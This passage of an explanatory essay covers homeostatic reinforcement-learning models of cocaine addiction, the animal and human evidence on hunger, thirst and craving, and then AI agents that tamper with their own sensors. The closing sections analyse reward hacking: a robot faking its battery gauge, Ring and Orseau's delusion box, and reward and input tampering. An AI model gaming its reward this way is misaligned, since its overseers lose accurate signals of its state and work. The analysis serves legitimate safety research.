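To simulate this, Keramati and colleagues gave each shock a fixed negative reward that did not depend on the animal's internal state. Suppose the shock is worth −5,000 in the example above. For an animal with a setpoint of 100, even a first dose at a level of zero is worth only 3,600, so it never presses. An animal with a setpoint of 200 still presses, but only when its level is below 65, instead of 190. These presses let it discover that the shocks have ended. Some of the short-access agents never pressed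 again, so they could not learn this.

Compulsion in this model is therefore quite mild. The escalated animal still responds to punishment, and it correctly weighs the shock against a larger need. This is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Vanderschuren and Everitt described in the previous section, in which a signal for shock failed to suppress cocaine seeking after prolonged use. A large enough need could outweigh the threat, but Keramati and colleagues did not simulate that experiment.

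Explaining relapse requires an additional assumption. After 32 six-hour sessions, rats in an experiment by Mihindou and colleagues had ten days of access to a lever that no longer did anything. Each day had five 45-minute blocks, which began with injections of 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 milligram of cocaine, respectively. On the first day, the rats stopped pressing during the first two blocks. After each cocaine injection, called a *priming* dose, they started again for a while, and they pressed more after larger doses.

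Keramati and colleagues explain this by letting h act as a cue as well as a need. Animals can tell whether they are under the influence of cocaine. In the first two blocks, the simulated animal learns that the lever does not work when it is sober, but learns nothing about what happens when it is intoxicated. The priming dose puts it back in the condition in which the lever always used to work, so it presses. The rats' pressing peaked 5 to 10 minutes after the largest dose. The model reproduces this delay because the injection takes h above the setpoint, where more cocaine would be unpleasant, and the animal waits for h to fall.

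By the tenth day, priming had much less effect on the rats. In the simulation, this was because the animal had learned that the lever did not work even when the animal was intoxicated, but its setpoint was still well above normal. Keramati and colleagues therefore predict that rats given real cocaine again after this training will return to escalated intake within a single six-hour session. If so, a treatment that exposes people to small doses until the doses stop causing craving would do little to prevent relapse.

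### Two tests with rats

Most of these results show that the model can reproduce known experimental findings. Keramati and colleagues also derived two new predictions and checked them against data from rats.

The first concerns differences between individuals. If pressing the lever takes some effort, an animal will not press for very small doses. The *critical dose* is the smallest one for which it will press. Suppose the effort of a press cancels out 200 units of reward in the example above. The critical dose for an animal at a level of zero is then about 1 if the setpoint is 100, and about 0.5 if it is 200. Animals with a higher setpoint should also have a higher maximum infusion rate, because they have more cocaine to replace. Across a group of rats, those with the lowest critical dose should therefore have the highest maximum rate.

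Keramati and colleagues looked for this relationship in earlier data from 17 rats that had taken cocaine at a range of doses. The two quantities were inversely correlated, as predicted (p < 0.01). This evidence is indirect because nobody measured the rats' setpoints. A rat that found cocaine more rewarding for some other reason might also start at a lower dose and take more infusions. The sample was also small, and the data came from Ahmed's own laboratory.

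The other test was a new experiment that distinguishes the 2017 model from its predecessors. In the satiety-threshold and allostatic models, an animal takes a dose as soon as h falls to the threshold, so h never drops below it. In the 2017 model, h swings around the setpoint, because this minimizes the average gap between the two. If the setpoint is 100 and a dose adds 40, the animal waits until h has fallen to 80, then takes a dose that raises it to 120.

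Suppose the experimenter cuts the dose to 5 without signaling the change. The animal still waits until h is 80, but the next infusion raises h only to 85, well short of the setpoint. The animal immediately takes more, raising h to 90, 95 and 100, and then settles into a faster rhythm of small doses. An animal with a threshold of 100 would never have let h fall below 100, so it would switch to the faster rhythm without a burst.

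Keramati and colleagues gave 21 rats two-hour sessions, with 1 milligram per infusion in the first hour and 0.125 milligrams in the second. They compared the first few intervals between infusions after the dose was cut with the average interval between the 10th and 20th infusions, by which time they assumed the rats had settled down. The first two intervals were significantly shorter than that average, which the older models did not predict.

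This is the better of the two tests because the models predict different outcomes, but it is not quite conclusive. Animals often respond in a burst when an expected reward, whether food or cocaine, suddenly shrinks or disappears. The researchers also averaged over each rat's last three sessions, so the rats had experienced the cut before and may have partly expected it. A more direct test would measure dopamine or cocaine levels just before each press. The 2017 model predicts that rats take their next dose at a lower level when doses are large, whereas a fixed threshold implies the same level for all doses.

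### A need that comes before the drug

The model has the awkward implication that an animal that has never had cocaine is already below its setpoint. In the model, a dose is rewarding only when it closes a gap, so without a deficit the animal would have no reason to take a second dose. Chronic use enlarges this deficit but doesn't create it.

Keramati and colleagues accept this and regard the theory as a model of vulnerable individuals, not of the resilient majority. But most laboratory rats will learn to take cocaine if the dose is high enough, so nearly all of them would have to be in deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that laboratory cages cause this deficit by depriving rats of the company, novelty and activity that would normally stimulate the reward system. They cite the Rat Park experiment, in which rats living together in a large, varied enclosure drank much less morphine than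 rats living alone in standard cages. Many later experiments with other drugs have also found that company or alternative activities reduce drug use.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that drug taking itself is currently the only objective measure of the initial gap, so whether a rat had a deficit can only be inferred from whether it takes cocaine. An independent measure of the regulated variable would remove this circularity.

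The suggestion about cages partly answers the complaint in *Rethinking computational models of addiction* that such models leave out the circumstances in which people use drugs. According to that critique, people often use drugs to cope with distress, poverty or isolation, and many recover without treatment when their circumstances improve. It also cites experiments in which rats with long drug histories consistently chose social contact over methamphetamine or heroin. In the 2017 model, company could reduce the need for cocaine by narrowing the gap. But the model does not represent company, stress or poverty, so a modeller can include them only by changing the regulated variable's starting point. It also cannot predict which circumstances would matter to a particular person.

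Craving poses a more specific problem for a moving setpoint. Grimm and colleagues found in 2001 that rats seek cocaine more intensely as time passes after their last dose, an effect called *incubation of craving*. The critique raises this finding against Norman and Tsibulsky's model of thresholds, but it also counts against the 2017 model, in which abstinence lowers the setpoint and so should reduce the need for cocaine. Keramati and colleagues mention research in which rats took less cocaine after abstinence while their craving grew. Their model accounts for the fall in intake but has no quantity that increases during abstinence.

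### Plans or habits?

Keramati and Gutkin's 2013 hierarchical model attributed compulsive drug use to habits that a person's plans no longer controlled. In 2017, Keramati and colleagues argued instead that seemingly compulsive drug use is goal-directed, and that the person is planning effectively to satisfy a need that has grown too large.

Keramati and colleagues' main evidence that cocaine seeking is not a habit is the regular rhythm of infusions. A habit stores one value for pressing the lever and updates it slowly. If the reward depends on the gap between the animal's internal state and its setpoint, an animal acting from habit would keep pressing past the setpoint until enough unpleasant overshoots had taught it to stop, then avoid the lever long after it needed cocaine again. Rats do not alternate between bursts and long pauses like this, even after escalation. Keramati and colleagues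 add that buying illegal drugs takes planning. In *Misdeed of the need*, Keramati, Ahmed and Gutkin (2017) argue more cautiously that a complete handover from planning to habit is unlikely.

The argument about rhythm rules out only a simple kind of habit. An animal that can sense how intoxicated it is could learn different habits for different levels, such as "press when low" and "wait when high". The model already uses intoxication as a cue to explain relapse, so a habit could presumably use it too.

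There is also direct evidence that cocaine users form habits easily. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* reports an experiment in which 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 people with no history of drug or alcohol abuse learned a new behaviour by trial and error. With prolonged training for rewards, the cocaine users responded better but became insensitive to the consequences of their actions. Prolonged training to avoid something unpleasant had no such effect. Because the experiment tested a new behaviour, it does not show that the participants' drug use was habitual.

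Evidence that animals choose other rewards over cocaine may not show that they are planning, either. *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative* (Vandaele, Vouillac-Mendoza and Ahmed, 2019) raises the possibility that a rat's preference for the alternative is also a habit. Ahmed had helped to develop the 2017 model, so even its proponents see the balance between habits and plans as unsettled. The setpoint shift does not depend on the answer, because a larger need would increase the reward for a dose whether the habit system or the planning system learned from it.

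### What the regulated variable might be

Keramati and colleagues propose that the abstract variable h corresponds to the steady level of dopamine signalling in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. During a session, rats quickly raise dopamine there and then keep it high, and they are more likely to take another dose once it has dropped by a certain amount. After escalation, they maintain a higher level than before. Drugs that weaken dopamine's effect in this region also make rats take cocaine faster, as expected if they were compensating.

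The evidence on the setpoint is patchier. Keramati and colleagues link a rising setpoint to the loss of a type of dopamine receptor called D2, using the formula

D2 level = 1000 / h∗

A setpoint of 100 corresponds to a D2 level of 10, and a setpoint of 200 to a level of 5. Monkeys with fewer D2 receptors take cocaine at a higher rate, and people with fewer report more pleasure from stimulants. Most of the evidence for escalation comes from rats, but experimenters have not consistently found fewer D2 receptors in the rat nucleus accumbens after escalation. Keramati and colleagues also make a more detailed proposal, that animals regulate the output of a particular group of neurons that respond to dopamine, but they describe it as speculative.

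*Rethinking computational models of addiction* gives further reasons to doubt that a single variable tied to dopamine can describe every addiction. Mice that cannot make dopamine still develop a preference for cocaine, and opioid receptors contribute to the rewarding effects of several drugs, including alcohol and nicotine. Keramati and colleagues chose cocaine because rats regulate their intake of it closely and because experimenters have collected far more data on escalation with cocaine than with any other drug. They expect the theory to extend to methamphetamine, which animals regulate in a similar way, but make no comparable case for heroin or alcohol. Their simulations also treat cocaine largely in isolation from hunger and thirst, even though drugs can interfere with feeding in mice.

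*An integrated homeostatic reinforcement learning theory of motivation explains the transition to cocaine addiction* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, describes cocaine as hijacking the brain's system for regulation and planning. This is hijacking in the sense used here if h stands for dopamine signalling as the brain's evidence that the animal has food, company or something worth doing, because cocaine produces that evidence without any of those things. If h instead stands for a level of dopamine signalling that the body needs in itself, cocaine meets the need, however badly the animal fares otherwise.

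It is also unclear whether the setpoint itself moves. Suppose it stays at 100, but long exposure to cocaine halves the sensitivity of the cells that respond to dopamine. A true level of 200 now produces a reading of 100, so the animal has to maintain 200 to feel as it did before. Its intake would rise exactly as if the setpoint had doubled. Keramati and colleagues propose something similar, that escalated animals keep dopamine high to compensate for neurons that have become less active. An experimenter cannot distinguish a higher target from a less sensitive sensor by counting lever presses, and would have to record dopamine and the activity of the neurons that respond to it in the same animals, before and after escalation.

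## False readings of hunger, thirst and bodily need

Food and water are easier to study than cocaine in one respect, because experimenters know which internal quantities each restores. They can let an animal taste something that never reaches its blood, or put food or water into its stomach without its tasting anything. These methods can show whether the animal is responding to its actual need, to its body's reading of that need, or to a reward signal that no longer depends on either.

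### Reward before digestion

A meal takes hours to digest. If an animal got no reward until the nutrients reached its blood, it would have done many other things in the meantime and could hardly learn which of them to repeat. Dopamine neurons in fact respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that an animal uses taste and smell to estimate how much a food or drink will change its internal state. They write K̂ for this estimate and K for the true change. The estimate determines the reward:

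r(H, K̂) = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The true change determines what happens to the body:

next H = H + K

An animal could inherit these estimates or learn them from the after-effects of earlier meals. Either way, they resolve an old objection to Hull's drive theory, that animals don't find food rewarding when an experimenter injects it into a vein, even though it reduces their need. Injected food has no taste or smell, so its estimated effect and reward are both zero.

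McFarland's experiments on thirst, published in 1969, distinguish between the two formulas. He trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then disconnected that key and added a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group, and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group quickly switched to the yellow key and slowed down as they drank their fill. The second group never adopted the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst. But when McFarland divided the water between mouth and stomach in various proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount regardless of the split.

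The table shows how the formulas produce both results for an animal that is 4 units short and receives portions of 1 unit. As in the earlier examples, the drive is the square of the gap.

| Portion | Estimated change | True change | Reward for first portion | Shortage afterwards | Reward for second portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mouth | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Half by mouth, half by tube | 0.5 | 1 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.75 |
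| By tube | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Taste only | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Keramati and Gutkin simulated the first three cases. Their agents took the same total amount of water in the first two, but more slowly when half went through the tube, because each peck was less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will also reach satiety faster when they get a larger share of the water by mouth.

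In the last row, the taste signals relief that never comes. The animal is still 4 units short after each portion, so the hundredth brings as much reward as the first. In the first section, homeostatic reward seemed to offer some protection, because a gauge that jumped to "full" and stuck there produced reward only once. That limit holds only if the reward and the reading change together. An agent that gets its reward from an estimate, while its reading of the need stays the same, can collect the same reward repeatedly.

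### Neurons that respond before the body changes

In Keramati and Gutkin's formulas, only the reward depends on an estimate, and the animal reads its own state accurately. Brain recordings suggest that these readings also change before the body's state does. *Parallels and Overlap* (Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, 2018) reviews work on *AgRP neurons*, hypothalamic cells that signal hunger. The sight of food alone quickly makes these cells less active. Similarly, certain neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the blood, become more active when an animal goes without water. Their activity falls within seconds of a drink, well before the concentration of the blood changes.

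The researchers who recorded the hunger neurons suggested that the early response slows the search for food once the animal has found some. Whatever its purpose, the early response means that the activity of a hunger or thirst neuron reflects a forecast as well as a measurement, and the forecast can be wrong even when the cell is working normally.

Animals also learn from the activity of hunger and thirst neurons. When experimenters used light to activate AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, animals came to avoid the flavour or place they had experienced at the time. They learned to repeat actions that suppressed thirst neurons in the subfornical organ. No water had entered the body, so the regulated variable had not changed. The experimenters had changed some step between the blood and the reward, but it is hard to say which. The animals responded to a false reading if thirst neurons are sensors,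 or to a false level of drive if the neurons already combine the reading with the setpoint.

A false forecast can fool an animal for longer if it affects only the reward than if it affects the reading itself. Suppose that the sight of food lowers the reading of hunger from 4 to 3, which gives a reward of 7, and that the food then turns out to contain nothing. If the reading climbs back to 4, drive rises again and the animal gets a reward of −7. This would cancel the first reward, apart from a small difference due to discounting, so the animal could be fooled only briefly. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, the forecast affects only the reward, so there is no later penalty and the animal can stop being fooled only by changing its estimate.

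### Taste without nutrition

The last row of the table closely matches *sham feeding*, a method physiologists have used since Pavlov's experiments with dogs. An experimenter fits an animal with a tube that drains swallowed food out of the gullet or stomach. The animal tastes and swallows as usual but absorbs little or nothing, and it typically eats far more than in a normal meal. The estimate is wrong here, while the variable and the reading of it seem to be correct, because the animal is hungry and continues to act hungry.

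Calorie-free sweeteners are a less drastic way to do the same thing. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will relieve their hunger. If so, experience should correct the mistake. Suppose each taste moves the animal's estimate a tenth of the way towards the true effect, which is zero for saccharin. After ten tastes the estimate would fall from 1 to 0.35, and the reward for an animal 4 units short of food would fall from 7 to about 2.7. After fifty tastes the reward would be close to zero.

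The gut sends signals that could correct an estimate in this way. In experiments that Hsu and colleagues describe, Sclafani and others paired particular flavours with infusions of glucose or fat into the stomach, and animals came to prefer those flavours. Researchers still disagree about whether the gut detects the nutrients or the brain detects them after they enter the blood. In either case, the animal has a second source of information about its food. The result also complicates the claim that food is not rewarding unless an animal can taste it. Signals from the gut may be able to raise the value of a flavour yet be too slow to teach an animal which key to peck.

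The correction seems to be incomplete, however. *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion* describes an experiment in which rats on restricted food could choose between saccharin and glucose solutions. The rats came to prefer saccharin by the second five-day block and continued to prefer it as the experimenters raised the glucose concentration from 4 to 8 percent, even though they were hungry and had weeks to learn which drink contained calories. The glucose may simply have tasted less sweet, but then the rats were choosing by taste rather than nutrition, which a fully corrected estimate would have prevented.

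Keramati and Gutkin have another formula that could explain this. To model overeating, they add a term T to the reward for foods rich in sugar, fat or salt:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

T does not depend on the animal's needs. If T is 5 in the example above, an animal at its setpoint still gains 4 from one more unit of food, since that unit raises drive by 1. The next unit raises drive by 3, leaving a gain of 2. The third raises it by 5, leaving no gain, so the animal stops about 2 units above its setpoint. In the published simulation, agents that started 50 units short of food also settled above their setpoint when they had the richer food, and they preferred it to ordinary food with the same number of calories.

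For saccharin, where K is zero, the formula gives a reward of T regardless of how often the animal drinks, how well fed it is or what it learns about calories. Keramati and Gutkin link T to the brain's own opioids. Drugs that block opioid receptors make palatable food less pleasant to people, and stimulating one type of opioid receptor in the nucleus accumbens makes animals eat more fatty food.

Animals may seek saccharin because they overestimate its calories and so falsely forecast relief, or because its sweetness adds T directly to the reward signal, even if their forecast is correct. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by testing animals that are not hungry. Overestimated calories should not attract an animal at its setpoint, because a forecast of surplus food gives a negative reward, whereas T should be as large as in a hungry animal.

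### Sweet water against cocaine

An addiction experiment in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) comes close to this test. Rats chose eight times a day between two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats first tried each lever twice, so they knew what they were choosing between. They always had food and ordinary water in their home cages.

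Ninety-four percent of rats preferred saccharin to cocaine. Among 43 rats that had never had either reward, the preference was clear by the second day. Thirst did not explain it, because rats offered plain water instead of saccharin chose cocaine. Increasing the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, did not change the preference. Lenoir and colleagues also tested 11 rats that had first had six hours of access to cocaine a day for 18 days and had escalated their intake from about 7 to 26 milligrams a day. After ten days of choosing between the two rewards, none preferred cocaine.

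Since these rats had plenty of food, an overestimate of calories alone does not easily explain their behaviour. They might have been slightly hungry during the sessions, but their preference for a calorie-free drink was strong and stable enough to suggest that sweetness is rewarding in itself. Lenoir and colleagues offer a third possibility, that the fault lies in the taste receptors. Sweet receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, so a concentrated sweetener may stimulate them more strongly than any food in the wild would have done.

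The result is also hard to reconcile with theories in which drugs overpower every other reward by releasing large amounts of dopamine. Lenoir and colleagues compared 18 published studies and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more than sucrose or saccharin does. If the size of that increase determined value, the rats should have chosen cocaine. Under Redish's model, the value of cocaine should also keep growing with each dose, so experienced rats should be the most likely to choose it.

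Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, tested that implication in rats with much more cocaine experience. One group had taken about 1,300 doses over six months and still chose cocaine only about 10 percent of the time. Across five years of the team's experiments, fewer than 15 percent of rats continued to choose cocaine after the heaviest past use. These rats chose it even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar.

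Cantin and colleagues also measured how much more the rats valued sweet water than cocaine, and found that cocaine had a definite but low value for them. They kept cocaine at two lever presses and gradually raised the number of presses required for sweet water. Rats were indifferent when sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine, and almost all of them switched to cocaine when it took 16 times as many. With the weakest saccharin solution, they were indifferent when the two took roughly the same number of presses.

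Another common method, in which each successive reward required three more presses than the one before, had produced the opposite result. The maximum number of presses the same rats would make for one reward was twice as high for cocaine as for sweet water. Cocaine builds up in the body during such a test and makes animals more active, so they press more for reasons unrelated to its value. When the experimenters added a ten-minute pause after each reward, the rats worked equally hard for both.

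However, these results do not show that sweetness always beats drugs. In earlier experiments, most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even when they lost a great deal of weight. In another, where the alternative was a sugar pellet, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* notes that changing the dose or the work required for a reward can overcome rats' preference for non-drug rewards, and that delaying the non-drug reward can also shift choices towards the drug. Delay may be especially important because sweet water is rewarding almost as soon as a rat starts drinking, whereas cocaine must first reach the brain. Lenoir and colleagues delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, which weakened the preference slightly but did not reverse it.

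Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) found a much more even split in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*. They offered 49 mice a choice between cocaine and a fatty solution, and 27 preferred cocaine. They had recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during separate trials with each reward. The difference between a mouse's dopamine responses to the cues for the two rewards predicted its choice, but the amount of dopamine that followed the reward did not.

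Before the cocaine experiment, Pascoli and colleagues had tested Redish's idea more directly, with mice that could press a lever to switch on a light in the brain that activated their dopamine neurons. As his model requires, the burst of dopamine at delivery of the stimulation persisted in well-trained mice, while the burst at delivery of the fatty solution disappeared. Yet more than 500 further trials with a short stimulation did not increase the response to its cue or make mice prefer it. When the researchers lengthened the stimulation from 2 bursts of light pulses to 30, about half of 27 mice switched their preference to it. The strength of the stimulation seems to have mattered much more than the number of times a mouse had received it.

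### Cocaine, morphine and the neurons for food and water

Choice experiments show which reward an animal prefers, but not whether a drug makes it feel fed. Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, looked for a brain region that responds to both drugs and bodily needs. They gave cocaine or morphine to mice that had gone without food or water overnight. Both drugs made the mice eat and drink less over the next half hour, and morphine suppressed eating for four hours. Mice that received either drug daily for five days ate less, drank less and lost weight.

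The researchers traced this effect to the nucleus accumbens. When they silenced neurons there, the drugs no longer reduced eating or drinking, but silencing the same region in drug-free mice did not change how much they ate or drank. They then recorded from individual neurons while mice ate, drank or received a drug. Most output neurons in this region carry one of two types of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. Almost all the D1 neurons that responded to a drug also responded to food or water. Only 5 of 111 D1 neurons responded to cocaine alone, and in the morphine experiment only 5 of 85 responded to morphine alone. D1 neurons that responded to food, water and cocaine responded most strongly to cocaine.

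Some of Tan and colleagues' other results count against the idea that the drugs simply make a starving mouse feel as if it has already eaten. When they activated D1 neurons directly with light, hungry mice ate less and preferred the place where they had been stimulated. Activating D2 neurons also made them eat less, but they avoided the place. A mouse may therefore stop eating because it feels good or because it feels bad, and we can't tell which from the amount it eats. Mice given cocaine or morphine also ate less than others when hungry during the three days after their last dose, when a false feeling of fullness from the drug should have worn off. Cocaine also disrupted the D1 neurons' usual patterns for starting, continuing and ending a meal.

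The mice lost weight, so the regulated variable was clearly not satisfied. It is harder to tell whether the sensor or the reward signal was disrupted. The accumbens receives few direct connections from the regions that sense hunger and thirst, so information about need must reach it indirectly. Keramati and Gutkin describe one route through the dopamine neurons, which leptin and insulin inhibit and ghrelin excites. Tan and colleagues found evidence for another through the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps to assign value. They activated eight inputs to the accumbens, and only activating the one from the orbitofrontal cortex reduced both eating and drinking.

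This wiring suggests that drugs interfere after the body has read its needs, when the brain assigns value to food and water. But Tan and colleagues recorded single neurons in the accumbens, not in the hunger and thirst centres, so the drugs could still cause a false reading at an earlier stage. The experimenters also injected the drugs, and a mouse that chooses when to take cocaine might respond differently. Tan and colleagues say that experiments with voluntary drug taking are still needed.

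"Hijacking" fits these results in one sense, because the drugs strongly activated neurons that normally respond to food and drink while the mice went without either. But the drugs may have produced only part of the signal of a met need, or made food less valuable to the mice without making them feel less hungry.

### Craving and the insula

Unlike mice, people can report whether they feel a need. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi and colleagues studied smokers with brain damage, including some with damage to the *insula*, a fold of the cortex that receives signals from inside the body. These smokers were more likely than those with damage elsewhere to quit easily and immediately, without relapsing and without a continuing urge to smoke.

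The insula seems to be necessary for the urge to smoke in at least some smokers, which suggests that the urge depends on how the brain represents the state of the body. Damage to the insula probably would not remove the body's adaptation to nicotine, so the need may have remained while the person stopped feeling it, as if the robot's gauge no longer showed a low battery. But the same result would occur if the insula turned accurate readings into a conscious urge, or if it helped compute the reward expected from a cigarette. A lesion removes everything the region contributes, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right. The evidence also comes from accidental injuries, which are rarely confined to a single region.

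Xiaosi Gu and Francesca Filbey proposed in 2017 that craving is an inference about the state of the body. On this view the brain has no direct access to the body's condition, and combines uncertain internal signals with what it expects from past experience and present surroundings. A simple version of such an inference is a weighted average:

estimated state = (w₁ × bodily signal + w₂ × expectation) / (w₁ + w₂)

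The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how reliable each source is. Suppose a smoker's setpoint for some nicotine-related quantity is 100 and the body's signals indicate 90. The smoker walks into a bar where they have usually been short of nicotine, so the expected level there is 50. If the two sources count equally, the estimate is 70, and the gap to the setpoint has tripled although nothing in the body has changed. If the bodily signal is vague and counts a third as much as the expectation, the estimate falls to 60. With drive as the square of the gap, the need for a cigarette then seems 16 times as large as it would from the bodily signal alone.

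Keramati and Gutkin's theory has a mathematical link to this kind of account. They propose that drive is equivalent to *surprise*, a measure of how improbable it is for an animal to find itself in a given state:

D(H) = −ln p(H)

p(H) is the probability of the state, up to a constant. A state with a drive of 4 is then only about 2 percent as probable as the setpoint, and reducing drive becomes the same goal as avoiding improbable states. The modeled animal still observes its state exactly, but a craving smoker in Gu and Filbey's account may be wrong about their own.

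Such an inference would explain how a cue can cause craving without any change in the body, but cues can also change the body. In an experiment Mansfield and Cunningham published in 1980, animals received ethanol every day after a distinctive signal. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the animals cooled markedly. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the signal appeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

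Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with an agent that could choose between a warming response and doing nothing. Its temperature was normal when the signal came, so it had nothing to correct yet. It learned to respond because warming reduced its total deviation from normal temperature over the following 24 hours. When the ethanol failed to arrive, the false prediction left the animal too warm, a real need that an accurate sensor would have detected.

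A smoker's or cocaine user's craving could arise in the same way. If a familiar cue makes the body prepare for a drug that does not come, the preparation pushes a regulated variable away from its setpoint, and the craving is a correct response to that change. If the cue changes only what the user expects, the variable has not moved and the craving is a false reading. Telling these apart would require measuring the regulated variable at the moment craving begins. Mansfield and Cunningham could do this with a thermometer, but nobody yet knows for certain which quantity to measure for nicotine or cocaine.

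## Why an agent would tamper with its internal sensors

In the cases so far, a drug, a sweetener or an experimenter disconnected the reward from the need. An agent that can act on its own sensors could do the same to itself. Suppose the cleaning robot from the first section, whose battery has a setpoint of 80 percent, is down to 20 percent. If drive is the square of the gap, measured in tens of percentage points, the robot's drive is 36. A charger that would fill the battery to 80 percent is ten steps away. The robot can also overwrite its battery gauge in one step so that it reads 80 percent.

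The robot's program computes drive from the gauge, so either act brings a reward of 36. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 36 that is ten steps away is worth about 32.6 now, so the robot does better by altering the gauge. The true charge stays at 20, but it appears nowhere in the calculation. (How much the robot can gain this way over a longer period depends on how its needs grow back.)

### The delusion box

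Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied a very general form of this choice. They gave an agent a *delusion box*, meaning any mechanism that lets it change its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box initially passes observations through unchanged. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists, but it can become more confident that it does as it explores.

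Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. Such an agent can't be built, because its calculations are uncomputable, but it is useful for showing what an agent with unlimited reasoning would do. Ring and Orseau compared four versions, which differ mainly in what they try to maximise.

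| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward between 0 and 1 that comes with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show a goal has been reached, the sooner the better | Shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
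| Knowledge seeker | Knowledge of which world it is in | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement learner's choice depends on P, its confidence that the box exists, and on r̄, its average reward without the box. Using the box brings at least P on average, because the reward is 1 whenever there is a box to use. Without the box, the agent gets at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if a world with no box would always pay the full reward. The box is therefore the better choice once

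P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 on average will use the box once it is two-thirds sure the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 needs to be 91 percent sure, so success at the intended task delays the switch to the box but does not prevent it.

The goal seeker needs much less evidence because its utility halves with each step it takes to reach the goal. Suppose its goal is to see a reading of 80, which takes one step with the box and ten by going to the charger. By Ring and Orseau's formula, it will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 512 chance that the box exists.

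The knowledge seeker behaves differently because it learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that it may be the most suitable design for a general artificial intelligence. The design is little help for a cleaning robot, whose job is to clean rather than to seek knowledge. Their arguments are not full proofs, so they label them "statements" and "arguments".

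Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner's use of the box to human drug use, but they note that the learner can still reason and receive information, since it only has to falsify its reward. The goal seeker and the predictor must replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to the human case. The cleaning robot falls somewhere in between because it computes its reward from the gauge. If it fakes the reward, it loses its only measure of its charge, but it can still see walls and dirt.

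They also considered agents that can die, in the sense that the environment can overwrite their programs. Under certain conditions, a reinforcement learner with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it gets the maximum reward as long as its program is intact. Similarly, a robot that earned reward for every moment its gauge read 80 would fake the reading and still recharge often enough to keep running. Under homeostatic reward, the robot would have no such motive to keep running, because a gauge stuck at 80 brings no further reward.

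In a simulation in *AIXIjs*, tampering depended on how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent searched the grid for ordinary reward until the tile that alters its sensors came within six steps, the limit of its planning. It then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else. It had been no less inclined to tamper before that point, but the tile was too far away to be included in its plans.

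### Tampering with the formula or with its input

The robot could also get its reward by changing the formula, for example by lowering the setpoint from 80 to 20. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this *reward function tampering* and distinguishes it from *input tampering*, in which the agent falsifies the information that goes into the formula. One example of input tampering is a self-driving car that stops driving because a bug it found in its GPS receiver makes it appear to be at its destination.

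They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, which show what affects what in a decision. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causes, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. For the robot, the important paths are these:

action → true charge → reading → reward

action → state of the gauge → reading → reward

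The designer wants the robot to use the first path, but the second leads to the same reward. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its reward. In the diagram, this requires a path along the arrows, solid or dotted, from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Without such a path, the agent has no such goal, however capable it becomes. A path makes the goal possible but does not guarantee it. For example, the gauge might be sealed, so that the robot's actions do not affect it.

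Everitt and colleagues assume that some changes to the gauge are legitimate, just as an agent with a camera may turn its head. Tampering means changing the relationship between the true charge and the reading beyond the range the designer intended. This definition applies even though the gauge is inside the robot, because the formula still receives the reading as an input. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* traces input tampering to partial observation, which makes it possible wherever a reward function has no access to the true state. A robot with 80 percent charge and an unaltered gauge gives the formula the same number as a robot with 20 percent charge and a gauge altered to read 80.

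A good remedy for tampering with the reward formula fails against tampering with the sensors. The remedy is for the robot to judge its plans by its present formula, including plans that would change the formula. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself. If the robot considers lowering the setpoint to 20, it compares the resulting charge of 20 with the present setpoint of 80, calculates a drive of 36 and sees no benefit. But if it considers altering the gauge, the present formula gives a drive of zero for the predicted reading of 80. Ring and Orseau likewise note that the Gödel machine would not stop an agent from using the delusion box.

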